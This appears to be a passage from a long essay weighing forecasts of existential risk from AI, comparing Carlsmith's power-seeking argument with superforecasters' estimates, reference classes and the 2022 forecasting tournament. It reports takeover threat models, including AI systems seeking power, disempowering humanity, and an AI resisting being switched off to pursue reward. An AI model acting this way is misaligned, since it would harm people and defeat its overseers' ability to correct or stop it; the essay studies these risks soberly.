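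The table compares the group's answers with Carlsmith's from 2021. Each premise assumes the ones above it, and each running product is the chance that every premise so far is true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
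| Aligned ones are much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| The problem grows until nearly everyone is disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did, and the product of those three probabilities is twice his. They thought misaligned systems were much less likely to go on to cause a trillion dollars of damage, but the products after that premise are still close, at 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. Most of the disagreement comes after that point. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that damage on this scale would lead to permanent disempowerment, while the superforecasters gave 5%.

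The superforecasters accepted the claims about technology and alignment more readily than the man who wrote them, which is evidence against the view that superforecasters simply dismiss speculative arguments about AI. They doubted that people would fail to contain the damage. The medians fit two explanations for this. Base rates may have affected their answers mainly at the later steps, because they know of many societies that recovered from disasters and no species that lost control to its machines. Or they may have had specific arguments about how people would contain a misaligned system.

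The forecasters' low figure for the last premise is partly a value judgment. Carlsmith considers whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe to be largely an ethical question, and he was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. This premise explains little of the gap between their overall estimate and his, because replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise their product only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

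When Good Judgment asked directly for the chance that all six premises were true, the group of superforecasters said 1%, about five times the product of its median estimates for each premise. Yudkowsky's criticism predicts a difference in this direction. Good Judgment had also added a survey question about whether the superforecasters' products differed from the estimates they would have given directly. But the group medians are poor evidence on this question, because the product of the medians can be far from the forecasters' own products. If three forecasters each give two premises 90% and a third 1%, but disagree about which premise deserves the 1%, the median for every premise is 90%. Those medians multiply to 73%, even though each forecaster's own product is below 1%.

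The superforecasters also answered differently when the question changed. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, half the figure they had given for Carlsmith's powerful agents. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith wasn't sure that they differ enough to justify the gap. The group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 at 6%, assuming that general intelligence arrived by 2070. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, which doesn't contradict the 1% because it covers a much longer period.

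Carlsmith didn't move his estimate far toward the group's. He said that the reviews he had read hadn't changed his mind much, that he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-term questions, and that he already knew many thoughtful people gave lower estimates. But he became somewhat more skeptical of his own inside view. This is close to the distinction between own-lights and all-things-considered credences, with the superforecasters' views counting only toward the second.

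### What if the whole argument is flawed?

Even a careful estimate for every premise leaves out the chance that something is wrong with the argument itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem using safety assessments of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. They pointed out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

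P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. You think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. Your estimate should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher than the report's. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

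Experts' arguments are probably flawed more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill someone. Arguments about future AI have been tested far less than biomedical papers or hospital procedures, so their error rate is presumably higher.

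An argument can go wrong in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. Carlsmith's calculation is easy to check, but his theory is less secure. He told Soares there was some chance that the whole practice of thinking of AI systems as roughly rational agents was misguided. Unlike an error in a single premise, that could make all the probabilities in his argument unreliable.

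The correction matters most for extreme estimates. Thorstad gave one of Carlsmith's premises 0.1% and another 0.5%, which brought his total to about one in five million. If there is even a 1% chance that his reasoning is flawed, and the risk of catastrophe would then be 5%, the total rises to about 0.05%, more than 2,000 times higher. The same correction lowers very high estimates. Someone who reaches Soares's 77%, but allows a 30% chance that the argument is flawed and thinks the risk would then be only 1%, should say about 54%.

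Allowing for a possible flaw in the argument can either lower or raise a middling estimate like Carlsmith's 5%. With the same 30% chance of a flaw, his figure falls to 3.8% if the risk is 1% when the argument is flawed, but rises to 9.5% if that risk is 20%.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith says that his scenario feels like one very specific way things could go, and that visions of the future like this are generally wrong. He tried to allow for this in his probabilities, though only hazily. Someone who lowers his 5% estimate only because they distrust such visions may be correcting for the same doubt twice.

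A second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses would reduce the chance that both are flawed. But the formula still requires an estimate of the risk if the argument fails, and that estimate can't come from the failed argument. The obvious source is the record of similar cases.

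## Which past cases should count as similar to advanced AI?

Seymour Fox could easily choose cases similar to Kahneman's curriculum project because other teams had set out to do nearly the same job. But he could also have compared the team with all academics writing a first textbook, or with everyone who had taken on a project for the Israeli Ministry of Education, and each comparison would probably have given a different failure rate. The reference class problem is that every event belongs to many classes, and its base rate depends on which one the forecaster picks.

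Choosing the narrowest reference class doesn't solve the problem, because narrower classes contain cases more like the one at hand but fewer of them. For advanced AI, the class of past encounters between humanity and machines that outperform it at everything is empty. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, argue that statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single probability. A forecast of an AI catastrophe concerns one event, so it can't be checked the way a hospital can check thousands of predictions about its patients.

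People compared cryonics to different past cases in a discussion under *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* (2010), a post by the LessWrong user taw. taw grouped it with promises of eternal or very long life, all of which have failed. Rolf Andreassen grouped it with technologies for reviving people who would once have counted as irreversibly dead, such as CPR and heart transplants. He then noticed that his examples all concerned the heart, which is basically a pump, while cryonics has to preserve a brain. Someone else suggested a comparison with people who had recovered after drowning in icy water.

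Another commenter, Roko, suggested that reference classes work because cases that look alike often share hidden causes. If so, choosing a class requires some theory of those causes, so even a person who distrusts abstract argument has to reason about how things work.

### Failed prophecies and survived scares

taw also put belief in the Singularity among beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. He called this class huge, gave it a success rate of 0%, and concluded that the Singularity deserved a very low probability. Skeptics still compare fear of AI with messianic and doomsday movements.

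The failed prophecies in taw's record show that someone announcing the end of the world is poor evidence that it will end. But they don't show how likely the end is if we ignore the announcement, just as a smoke detector's false alarms don't show how often houses burn down. For human extinction, the record could contain only failed predictions, because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

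Some people who worry about AI accept part of the comparison. One of them wrote that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, share religious fundamentalists' willingness to take weird ideas seriously. He trusted the AI argument anyway because he thought its supporters did much more than most millenarians to invite criticism and check their reasoning. That is a claim about how often they are wrong, and a sympathetic insider isn't the ideal person to judge it.

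Inventions that people once feared make a better class, since they at least resemble AI in being technologies. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, estimated the chance that such an invention would cause human extinction. None has, but a record of zero doesn't imply a probability of zero. His starting assumption, which statisticians call a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, leads to this formula:

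Expected rate = (0.5 + number of extinctions) ÷ (1 + number of threatening inventions)

Freitas-Groff's estimates range from 0.61% to 6.33% per invention or category of inventions. The formula gives the low figure for about 81 survived cases and the high one for about seven. A prior that treats every rate as equally likely would roughly double the low figure, to 1.2%. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the prior and that people will disagree about which inventions seemed threatening.

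Surviving seven scares is weak evidence of safety. If each had carried almost a 49% risk of extinction, humanity would still have had about a 1% chance of surviving them all. By the same 1% standard, surviving 81 scares rules out risks above about 5.5% each.

Species survival gives a much lower rate. Mammal species typically last around a million years, which implies roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction per century. This is a reasonable starting point for estimating the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but those species didn't build anything like AI.

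The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to reorganize the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society at a similar pace, as people and institutions adapt. This comparison can be used to estimate the speed of change but not the probability of catastrophe. Slow adoption would, however, give people time to notice failures and fix them. The comparison is least useful for judging the scenario that most worries Yudkowsky, in which a system gains power without waiting for organizations to adopt it.

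### Displaced species, conquests and growth jumps

People who think the risk is high often point out that humans drove many less intelligent species to extinction. Freitas-Groff quantified this comparison using data such as the share of large animals that died out soon after humans arrived. The table compares his fifty-year estimates for this class of cases with those for threatening inventions and for other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids and bioterrorism. The averages give less weight to evidence he found less informative.

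| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species faced with a newly intelligent one | 0% | 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

The choice of average greatly affects the result. An arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by their number, while a geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, so very small estimates lower it much more. For displaced species, the arithmetic mean is about thirteen times the geometric mean.

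The animal comparison is also weak because people will choose how to build and test AI and may be able to switch off a system that misbehaves, while mammoths had no such control over their hunters. Freitas-Groff adds that the biological causes of extinction may differ from anything AI would do. On the other hand, the low figures for other threats may understate the danger from a system that pursues goals, which asteroids don't do.

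Conquests by better-equipped societies are closer in one respect, because both sides were human and the losers could plan. The usual examples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro in Peru, who overthrew large empires with small forces. But a list of famous conquests omits the expeditions that failed, so it can't be used to estimate how often such attempts succeed. Disease and local allies also helped the Spanish, and it isn't clear what would help an AI system in the same way.

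Hanson compares advanced AI to earlier jumps in growth. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) reports his figures. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the population of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson extrapolated that the next mode of growth would have a doubling time of a week or two.

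The three jumps sped up growth by factors of roughly 150, 270 and 60, and dividing 15 years by those factors gives a doubling time of three weeks to three months. A reader of Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View* thought Hanson had missed many earlier shifts, including the evolution of multicellular life. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson conceded that this kind of theory is less testable than one in physics. It also predicts sudden change without giving the chance that the change will be catastrophic.

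Freitas-Groff combined his reference classes in several ways and got a probability of extinction from AI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. His figures for AI control over humanity's resources were higher, from 5% to 60%. Some of those figures are based on the share of resources that governments and corporations control today, and few people would call that level of control a catastrophe.

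### When might AGI arrive?

Reference classes can also help to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person, will arrive. In 2021, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a report on what he called semi-informative priors. He asked what someone should expect who knew when AI research began and how often ambitious research goals succeed, but had no detailed knowledge of AI systems. If p is the chance of success in the first year of research, and n years have passed without success, his basic rule is:

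P(AGI next year | n years without it) = 1 ÷ (1/p + n)

Each year of failure lowers the estimate a little. Davidson's central value for p was 1 in 300, based on classes such as technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. If the count starts in 1956, when AI became a research field, the chance of AGI is 1 in 364 for 2021 and about 4% by the end of 2036. He also tried measuring effort by the number of researchers and by computing power, both of which had grown quickly, and arrived at a central estimate of about 8% by 2036.

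Davidson deliberately excluded AI systems' abilities from the method, so even spectacular progress short of AGI would lower the estimate from the basic rule. He meant it as a starting point that other evidence could raise or lower.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky replied that taw's skepticism belonged to the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which he said also had a success rate of zero. He then told taw it was his move in the game of reference class tennis, in which each side answers the other's reference class with one that supports its own conclusion.

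Another person objected that taw had predicted slow changes, not an unchanging future. CronoDAS argued that life for the average person had changed little between the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and that not much had happened between the extinction of the dinosaurs and the beginnings of human culture either. AngryParsley answered that this showed how badly the method could fail, since it would have missed everything that came next. taw replied that a long record without extreme events makes one unlikely, not impossible. When someone asked Yudkowsky why taw's skepticism belonged in the reference class Yudkowsky had chosen, he said that it didn't, and that he didn't believe in reference class tennis.

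The phrase goes back at least to November 2009, when Yudkowsky used it in a comment on the post *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (taw, 2009). He suspected that people play these games because their beliefs come partly from intuition, which they defend by pointing to cases that look similar. His own rule was to examine the thing itself.

Before the Wright brothers flew, powered airplanes and perpetual motion machines both had a record of zero successes. But people knew that birds could fly, and physics gave them independent reasons to think perpetual motion was impossible. CronoDAS accepted this but said he still wouldn't have believed the Wrights until they showed that they had an airplane, because cranks greatly outnumber successful inventors. His doubt seems reasonable, since knowing that something is possible doesn't tell you whether the person promising it is right.

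### Selective use of precedents

Someone who rejects AI catastrophe because past technology scares came to nothing should also judge AI's promised benefits by the record of past inventions. Freitas-Groff estimated, again as a weighted average, that a major invention has roughly a 14% chance of transforming society. An optimist who cites the past scares but predicts enormous economic growth because intelligence is useful for everything has switched from base rates to abstract argument.

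Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this inconsistency because they expect the benefits to arrive slowly too. But they rely on a reference class to predict how AI will spread while denying that any exists for extinction. This is defensible, since historians can measure how quickly many technologies spread, though it makes much of their case depend on AI being similar to electricity.

Pessimists can also be selective about precedents. In October 2005, Yudkowsky told Hanson that no past situation was similar enough to AI to give an outside view of when it would arrive, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer should be. Five years later, he wrote that if he had to choose a reference class for self-improving AI, he would group it with the origin of life and the beginning of human design. He said he would rather not reason by analogy at all, so this was at most a minor inconsistency.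 Pessimists are harder to excuse if they reject every reassuring precedent as too different from AI but cite the extinction of the mammoths as a warning.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had a similar argument about aliens in the comments on *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Hanson thought the obvious outside view was to judge contact with aliens by the record of earlier contacts between societies. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson didn't extrapolate the trend toward more peaceful contact, as he seemed to do when he argued that AI systems would trade with people. Yudkowsky thought Hanson had used an inside view to choose between the record and the trend.

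### Does the outside view end the argument too early?

In that post, Yudkowsky mainly objected to people who cite the outside view as a reason to stop considering arguments. He accepted the experiments behind it. In one, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who made no such plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they usually did.

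A student's next essay is much like the last one, and the same habits will probably delay it. Yudkowsky compared predicting that delay from past essays to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many others. He saw no comparable reason to base conclusions about self-improving AI on the invention of farming. He preferred to reason about causes and make only weak, vague predictions.

Hanson replied that he had spent more time than most people engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments, so he was hardly trying to end the conversation. He thought inside and outside views lay on a continuum, and what mattered was how well grounded a forecaster's concepts were. He challenged Yudkowsky to examine how well other people had done using concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Another commenter thought it was fair for Hanson to predict that a certain kind of evidence would be weak, as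 long as he was willing to look at it. Freitas-Groff similarly says people should use reference classes to start the conversation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, later proposed that people stop using the term "outside view" and name the specific method they are using. He had noticed people applying the term to reference classes, trend extrapolation, deference to experts and even the feeling that an idea sounds too weird. He had also heard people use both "outside view" and "inside view" for the same model of when advanced AI would arrive. He worried that the term gives all these methods the prestige of the experiments on reference classes.

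One critic replied that people usually make clear which method they mean, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough. Another agreed that people misuse the term but found the basic distinction between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms too useful to give up. Yudkowsky predicted that people would just call their favorite analogies "reference class forecasting". He proposed treating a forecast as an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than the past cases differ from each other.

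His rule correctly separates the students' essays from most comparisons with AI, but it is easier to satisfy with a very mixed class. Animal brains, farms and factories differ so much from each other that self-improving AI might qualify as another member, even though we can predict little about what happens next from such a varied class. The rule therefore works best together with Yudkowsky's other requirement, that similar forces be at work in every case.

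### Should policy use extinction probabilities at all?

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI has neither a suitable reference class nor a comparable theory, so forecasters are mostly putting numbers on their intuitions. They also argue that a good record on common events can't show that a forecaster is accurate about such a rare one. They would prefer governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

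A wide range of estimates can still be useful. Freitas-Groff argues that even when there are many reference classes, some are more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a very high or low estimate.

Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) thinks people rightly stay more worried about risks they can't analyze well. If someone initially gives each of several possible catastrophes a 10% chance, clear evidence will usually reduce her worry about the ones she can study. She will stay worried about AI because the evidence about it is largely fuzzy analogies and abstract arguments. Garfinkel also suspects that some people start near 50% and want evidence before lowering their estimate, while he and others start low and want evidence before raising it. Weak evidence will leave both groups close to where they started.

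Governments also have to decide which safety rules to adopt, and an expensive rule may be worthwhile if the risk of extinction is 5% but not if it is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works well for policies with other benefits, such as better cybersecurity, but it is less helpful for an expensive measure whose only purpose is to prevent extinction.

### How to limit cherry-picking

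Forecasters could name their reference classes before looking up the rates, so that the rates don't influence their choice. This is hard to do for AI because they already know that past predictions of doomsday were wrong and that mammoths went extinct. They could instead first agree on which features matter, such as whether the threat pursues goals and whether people can correct early mistakes, and then include every past case that has those features.

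Weighting several classes makes it harder to get a preferred answer by choosing one convenient class. With equal weights, the three arithmetic means in the table average about 3.5%. Putting 80% of the weight on other proposed causes of extinction and 10% on each of the other two classes gives about 1.1%. A skeptic who weights those two classes equally would have to put more than 98% of the weight on other proposed causes to get below 0.1%. No set of weights gives more than 6.7%, so someone who thinks extinction is likely needs either the most extreme figures for displaced species or an argument about how AI works.

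The method also needs testing on cases with known outcomes. Under taw's 2010 post, the commenter Larks pointed out that people had repeatedly feared that shortages would end economic growth, and anyone who ignored the details and predicted growth of 2% to 3% would have been right. Yudkowsky replied that the examples might be cherry-picked and offered nuclear weapons, powered flight and the internet as counterexamples. Larks answered that none of these had changed the long-run growth trend. Both had chosen their examples after seeing the results.

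A fairer test would draw old questions at random and use only forecasts that people wrote down at the time. The commenter taw claimed that nobody had predicted the fall of the Soviet Union, but another commenter said that everyone he knew in the intelligence community in the late 1980s had expected it within five or ten years. Hanson asked whether anyone had documented this. The second commenter doubted it. After asking around, he could report only two firm predictions, one made partly after the fact.

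## How far apart were experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields relevant to existential risk to estimate the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons and other causes by dates up to 2100, and to explain their answers. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, swaps the sizes of the two groups, but this must be a mistake because her own table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions.

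The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, wasn't sure that anything in recorded history would count as a catastrophe, because even the Black Death took decades to kill about 20% of the world. Carlsmith's argument covers futures in which AI systems take permanent control but most people survive. The tournament's definitions leave these out, so its figures aren't directly comparable with his.

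### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They later joined teams, discussed the questions, and wrote a joint summary of the best arguments for the team's median forecast and for plausible higher and lower ones. By the end of the fourth and last stage, everyone had been able to read and challenge other people's forecasts and revise their own.

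The organizers rewarded accuracy on short-run questions and rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Accuracy on extinction by 2100 was harder to reward, partly because forecasters who correctly predicted it would not be alive to collect a prize. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good early signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find.

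For dates after 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave her own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closer those predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts, the higher her score. Suppose she thinks a disaster has a 10% chance but expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.5%. She can report both numbers honestly, and if the median turns out to be 0.4%, she scores well whether or not her 10% was sensible.

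Reciprocal scoring assumes that careful forecasters tend to end up near the truth, so trying to find the truth is a good way to predict their forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested it by randomly assigning some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring against real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group with neither kind of scoring. But the researchers could check the answers to those questions. If most forecasters share a mistake about 2100, reciprocal scoring will reward whoever predicts the mistake.

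### The forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For AI alone, Hadshar reports that the AI experts gave a 12% chance of catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction, while the superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

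Individual forecasts of extinction from AI differed far more than the two group medians, which were eightfold apart. Seven of the 163 people who answered gave exactly zero, and six of them were superforecasters. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts everyone's forecasts into yearly risks. Converting them back to the whole period gives a median of about 1% for the nonzero forecasts across both groups. About one in twenty of these was below one in a million, and about one in twenty was above 37%.

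Disagreement about whether artificial general intelligence would arrive explains only part of the gap between the two groups. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that it would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. For extinction by 2200, the superforecasters' median rose to 3% but the experts' rose only to 7%, which suggests that some of the disagreement was about how soon disaster would follow. These comparisons are rough because the survey didn't define extinction or specify its cause.

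The superforecasters still thought AI risk deserved attention despite their low estimates. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share of each.

### The gaps for nuclear war and pandemics

If the groups differ in their general style of reasoning, they should disagree about other dangers too. The table compares the superforecasters' medians with those of experts on each danger. The nuclear figures come from the institute's own summary, and the pathogen figures from Bridget Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

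| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that danger | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Catastrophe from natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from all pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% | 84 |

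The institute reports that the groups were furthest apart on AI, measured in percentage points. Ratios are more useful for detecting a general habit, because two people who both consider a risk tiny can't differ by many points. Measured by ratio, the groups disagreed about nuclear extinction almost as much as about extinction from AI. The ratio for pathogens is far higher, but only seven experts answered those questions, in a survey without discussion.

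Similar ratios between the two groups' forecasts can come from different disagreements. On AI, most of the gap already appeared in their forecasts of catastrophe, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity. On nuclear weapons, the groups were much closer about catastrophe and disagreed mostly about whether the rest of humanity would then die. The institute suggests that this could reflect different views of nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the climate. Nobody has tested the models behind the theory, and some forecasters suspected that arms control campaigners had made the models' predictions too dire. If superforecasters gave those models less weight than experts did, they were doubting an untested theory unrelated to AI.

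Knowledge of the subject doesn't seem to explain the nuclear gap. Experts in other fields also put nuclear catastrophe at 8%, and general experts on existential risk put it at about 7%. Those two groups put nuclear extinction at 0.19% and 0.7%, well above the superforecasters' 0.074%. The institute had recruited some experts through organizations concerned with existential risk, so perhaps they were already more worried about every danger.

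Each row of the table covers different experts, but the institute also compared the same people's answers to different questions. Participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This is good evidence that some of the disagreement isn't specific to AI. General pessimism would produce the same correlation, however, so it isn't good evidence about trust in argument.

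A habit of avoiding very small numbers would also inflate estimates of extinction risk. The public's median estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million after the organizers changed the examples and asked for odds rather than percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

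Natural pandemics allow something like the test that Kahneman's curriculum suggested, because here the base rate points to a high risk. Several teams calculated that past epidemics implied a 20% to 24% chance of a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. According to Alexander, the experts gave about 8% and the superforecasters about 4%. People who always trusted base rates over arguments should have stayed closer to 20%, but the superforecasters moved further from it than the experts did. They had good reasons, such as vaccines and better hygiene, but those are reasons to think this century will differ from the past. On this question, the superforecasters seem to have been guided more by an expectation that disasters will be avoided than by a distrust of arguments.

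### How each side argued

Hadshar collected the main arguments about AI from the teams' written summaries. Forecasters who thought extinction unlikely often argued that killing everyone would be logistically difficult. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes. Another thought an AI system would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons. Others expected the world's armies to fight back, or governments to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

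These are premises about what AI systems would want and how people would respond. The same side also appealed to past cases in which enthusiasts had predicted human-level AI too early. Those cases justified less confidence than that side thought. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that, on the questions with known answers, participants, and especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress.

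People with high estimates argued that an AI system pursuing a reward would have an incentive to stop anyone from switching it off. They expected companies and armies to hand over control because AI would be more efficient. They answered logistical objections by arguing that advanced AI could develop weapons nobody has thought of. They also cited evidence from existing systems. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, could do simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it. In an earlier forecasting contest, people had underestimated AI progress on most tests but overestimated it on the one most closely related to safety.

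The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity, than about how much harder it would be to kill everyone. The superforecasters' median probability for extinction from AI was about 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the AI experts' was 25% of theirs. Both groups thought killing everyone would be much harder, so views about that difficulty can't explain much of the gap between them.

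Forecasters also got different answers from base rates. On nuclear weapons, many used a base rate of zero because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Some counted the bombings as one or two hostile uses in 77 years, while others excluded the Second World War as an exceptional case. One team said such choices could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

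Some forecasters who started from zero used the rule of three. Under this rule, if something hasn't happened in *n* years, its yearly probability is unlikely to be above about 3/*n*. For 77 years, that limit is nearly 4% a year, more than thirty times the yearly risk implied by the nuclear experts' estimate of 8% by 2100. The record alone can't justify an estimate as low as either group's.

The summaries therefore show people on both sides mixing arguments with precedents. They can't show which reasons mattered most, because each team had to present the case for both higher and lower figures whatever its members believed, and some people wrote much more than others.

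### Why did so few people change their minds?

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence as ideal Bayesians, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when events are unlikely to embarrass them.

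They support this with two findings about the participants most concerned about AI. These participants gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because the usual argument for AI risk is about systems much more capable than any that existed in 2022. Someone who accepted that argument for good reasons could also expect the next few years to be fairly ordinary. The second is stronger evidence, because it shows that these participants misjudged how widely others shared their view. But neither finding explains why the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts.

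Participants who commented on the institute's announcement had more practical explanations. One said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and that his teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements properly. One commenter put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Because there was so little real conversation, the tournament is a poor test of whether better discussion could have brought the groups closer.

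The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts, as measured by their reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for the top fifth on this measure, compared with 0.38% for the whole group. Among AI experts, the median was 0.24% for the top fifth, compared with 3% for the whole group, but that top fifth was only five people.

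The superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another. Their scores would be a reason to trust the lower estimates only if this reflected good judgment about the future. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so they may have known their colleagues' views. That can't explain why high scorers within each group also gave lower estimates. But people who were very worried about AI and overestimated everyone else's worry would have lost points even if they were right about AI.

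### Had the participants met the argument?

Alexander found the results awkward because he put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above either group's median. He objected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and suggested that this might include some of the AI experts, if they made robot arms. He thought a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, probably wasn't enough for even a smart person to understand the topic. He didn't blame the incentives or think the forecasters were stupid.

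He relied mainly on the account of Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more concerned about AI. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met in the tournament, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He had the most success with someone who doubted that an AI system could ever understand causality. After McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causal reasoning, that forecaster began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would pass human abilities, but the organizers wanted people to spread their attention across many of the 59 questions.

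He saw only a small part of the tournament, but his account helps explain why the discussions changed so few minds. It is a less convincing explanation for the low estimates themselves. The teams' summaries included the main arguments for AI risk, at least in brief. The superforecasters who later assessed Carlsmith's six premises had certainly encountered the argument, yet they gave all six together only a 1% chance of being true.

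Alexander lowered his own estimate to between 20% and 25%. He was tempted to defer to the experts when he imagined them applying their expertise to the problem, but found it harder to defer when he heard their actual arguments, which he thought were bad.

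## Do the concerned and the skeptical reason differently?

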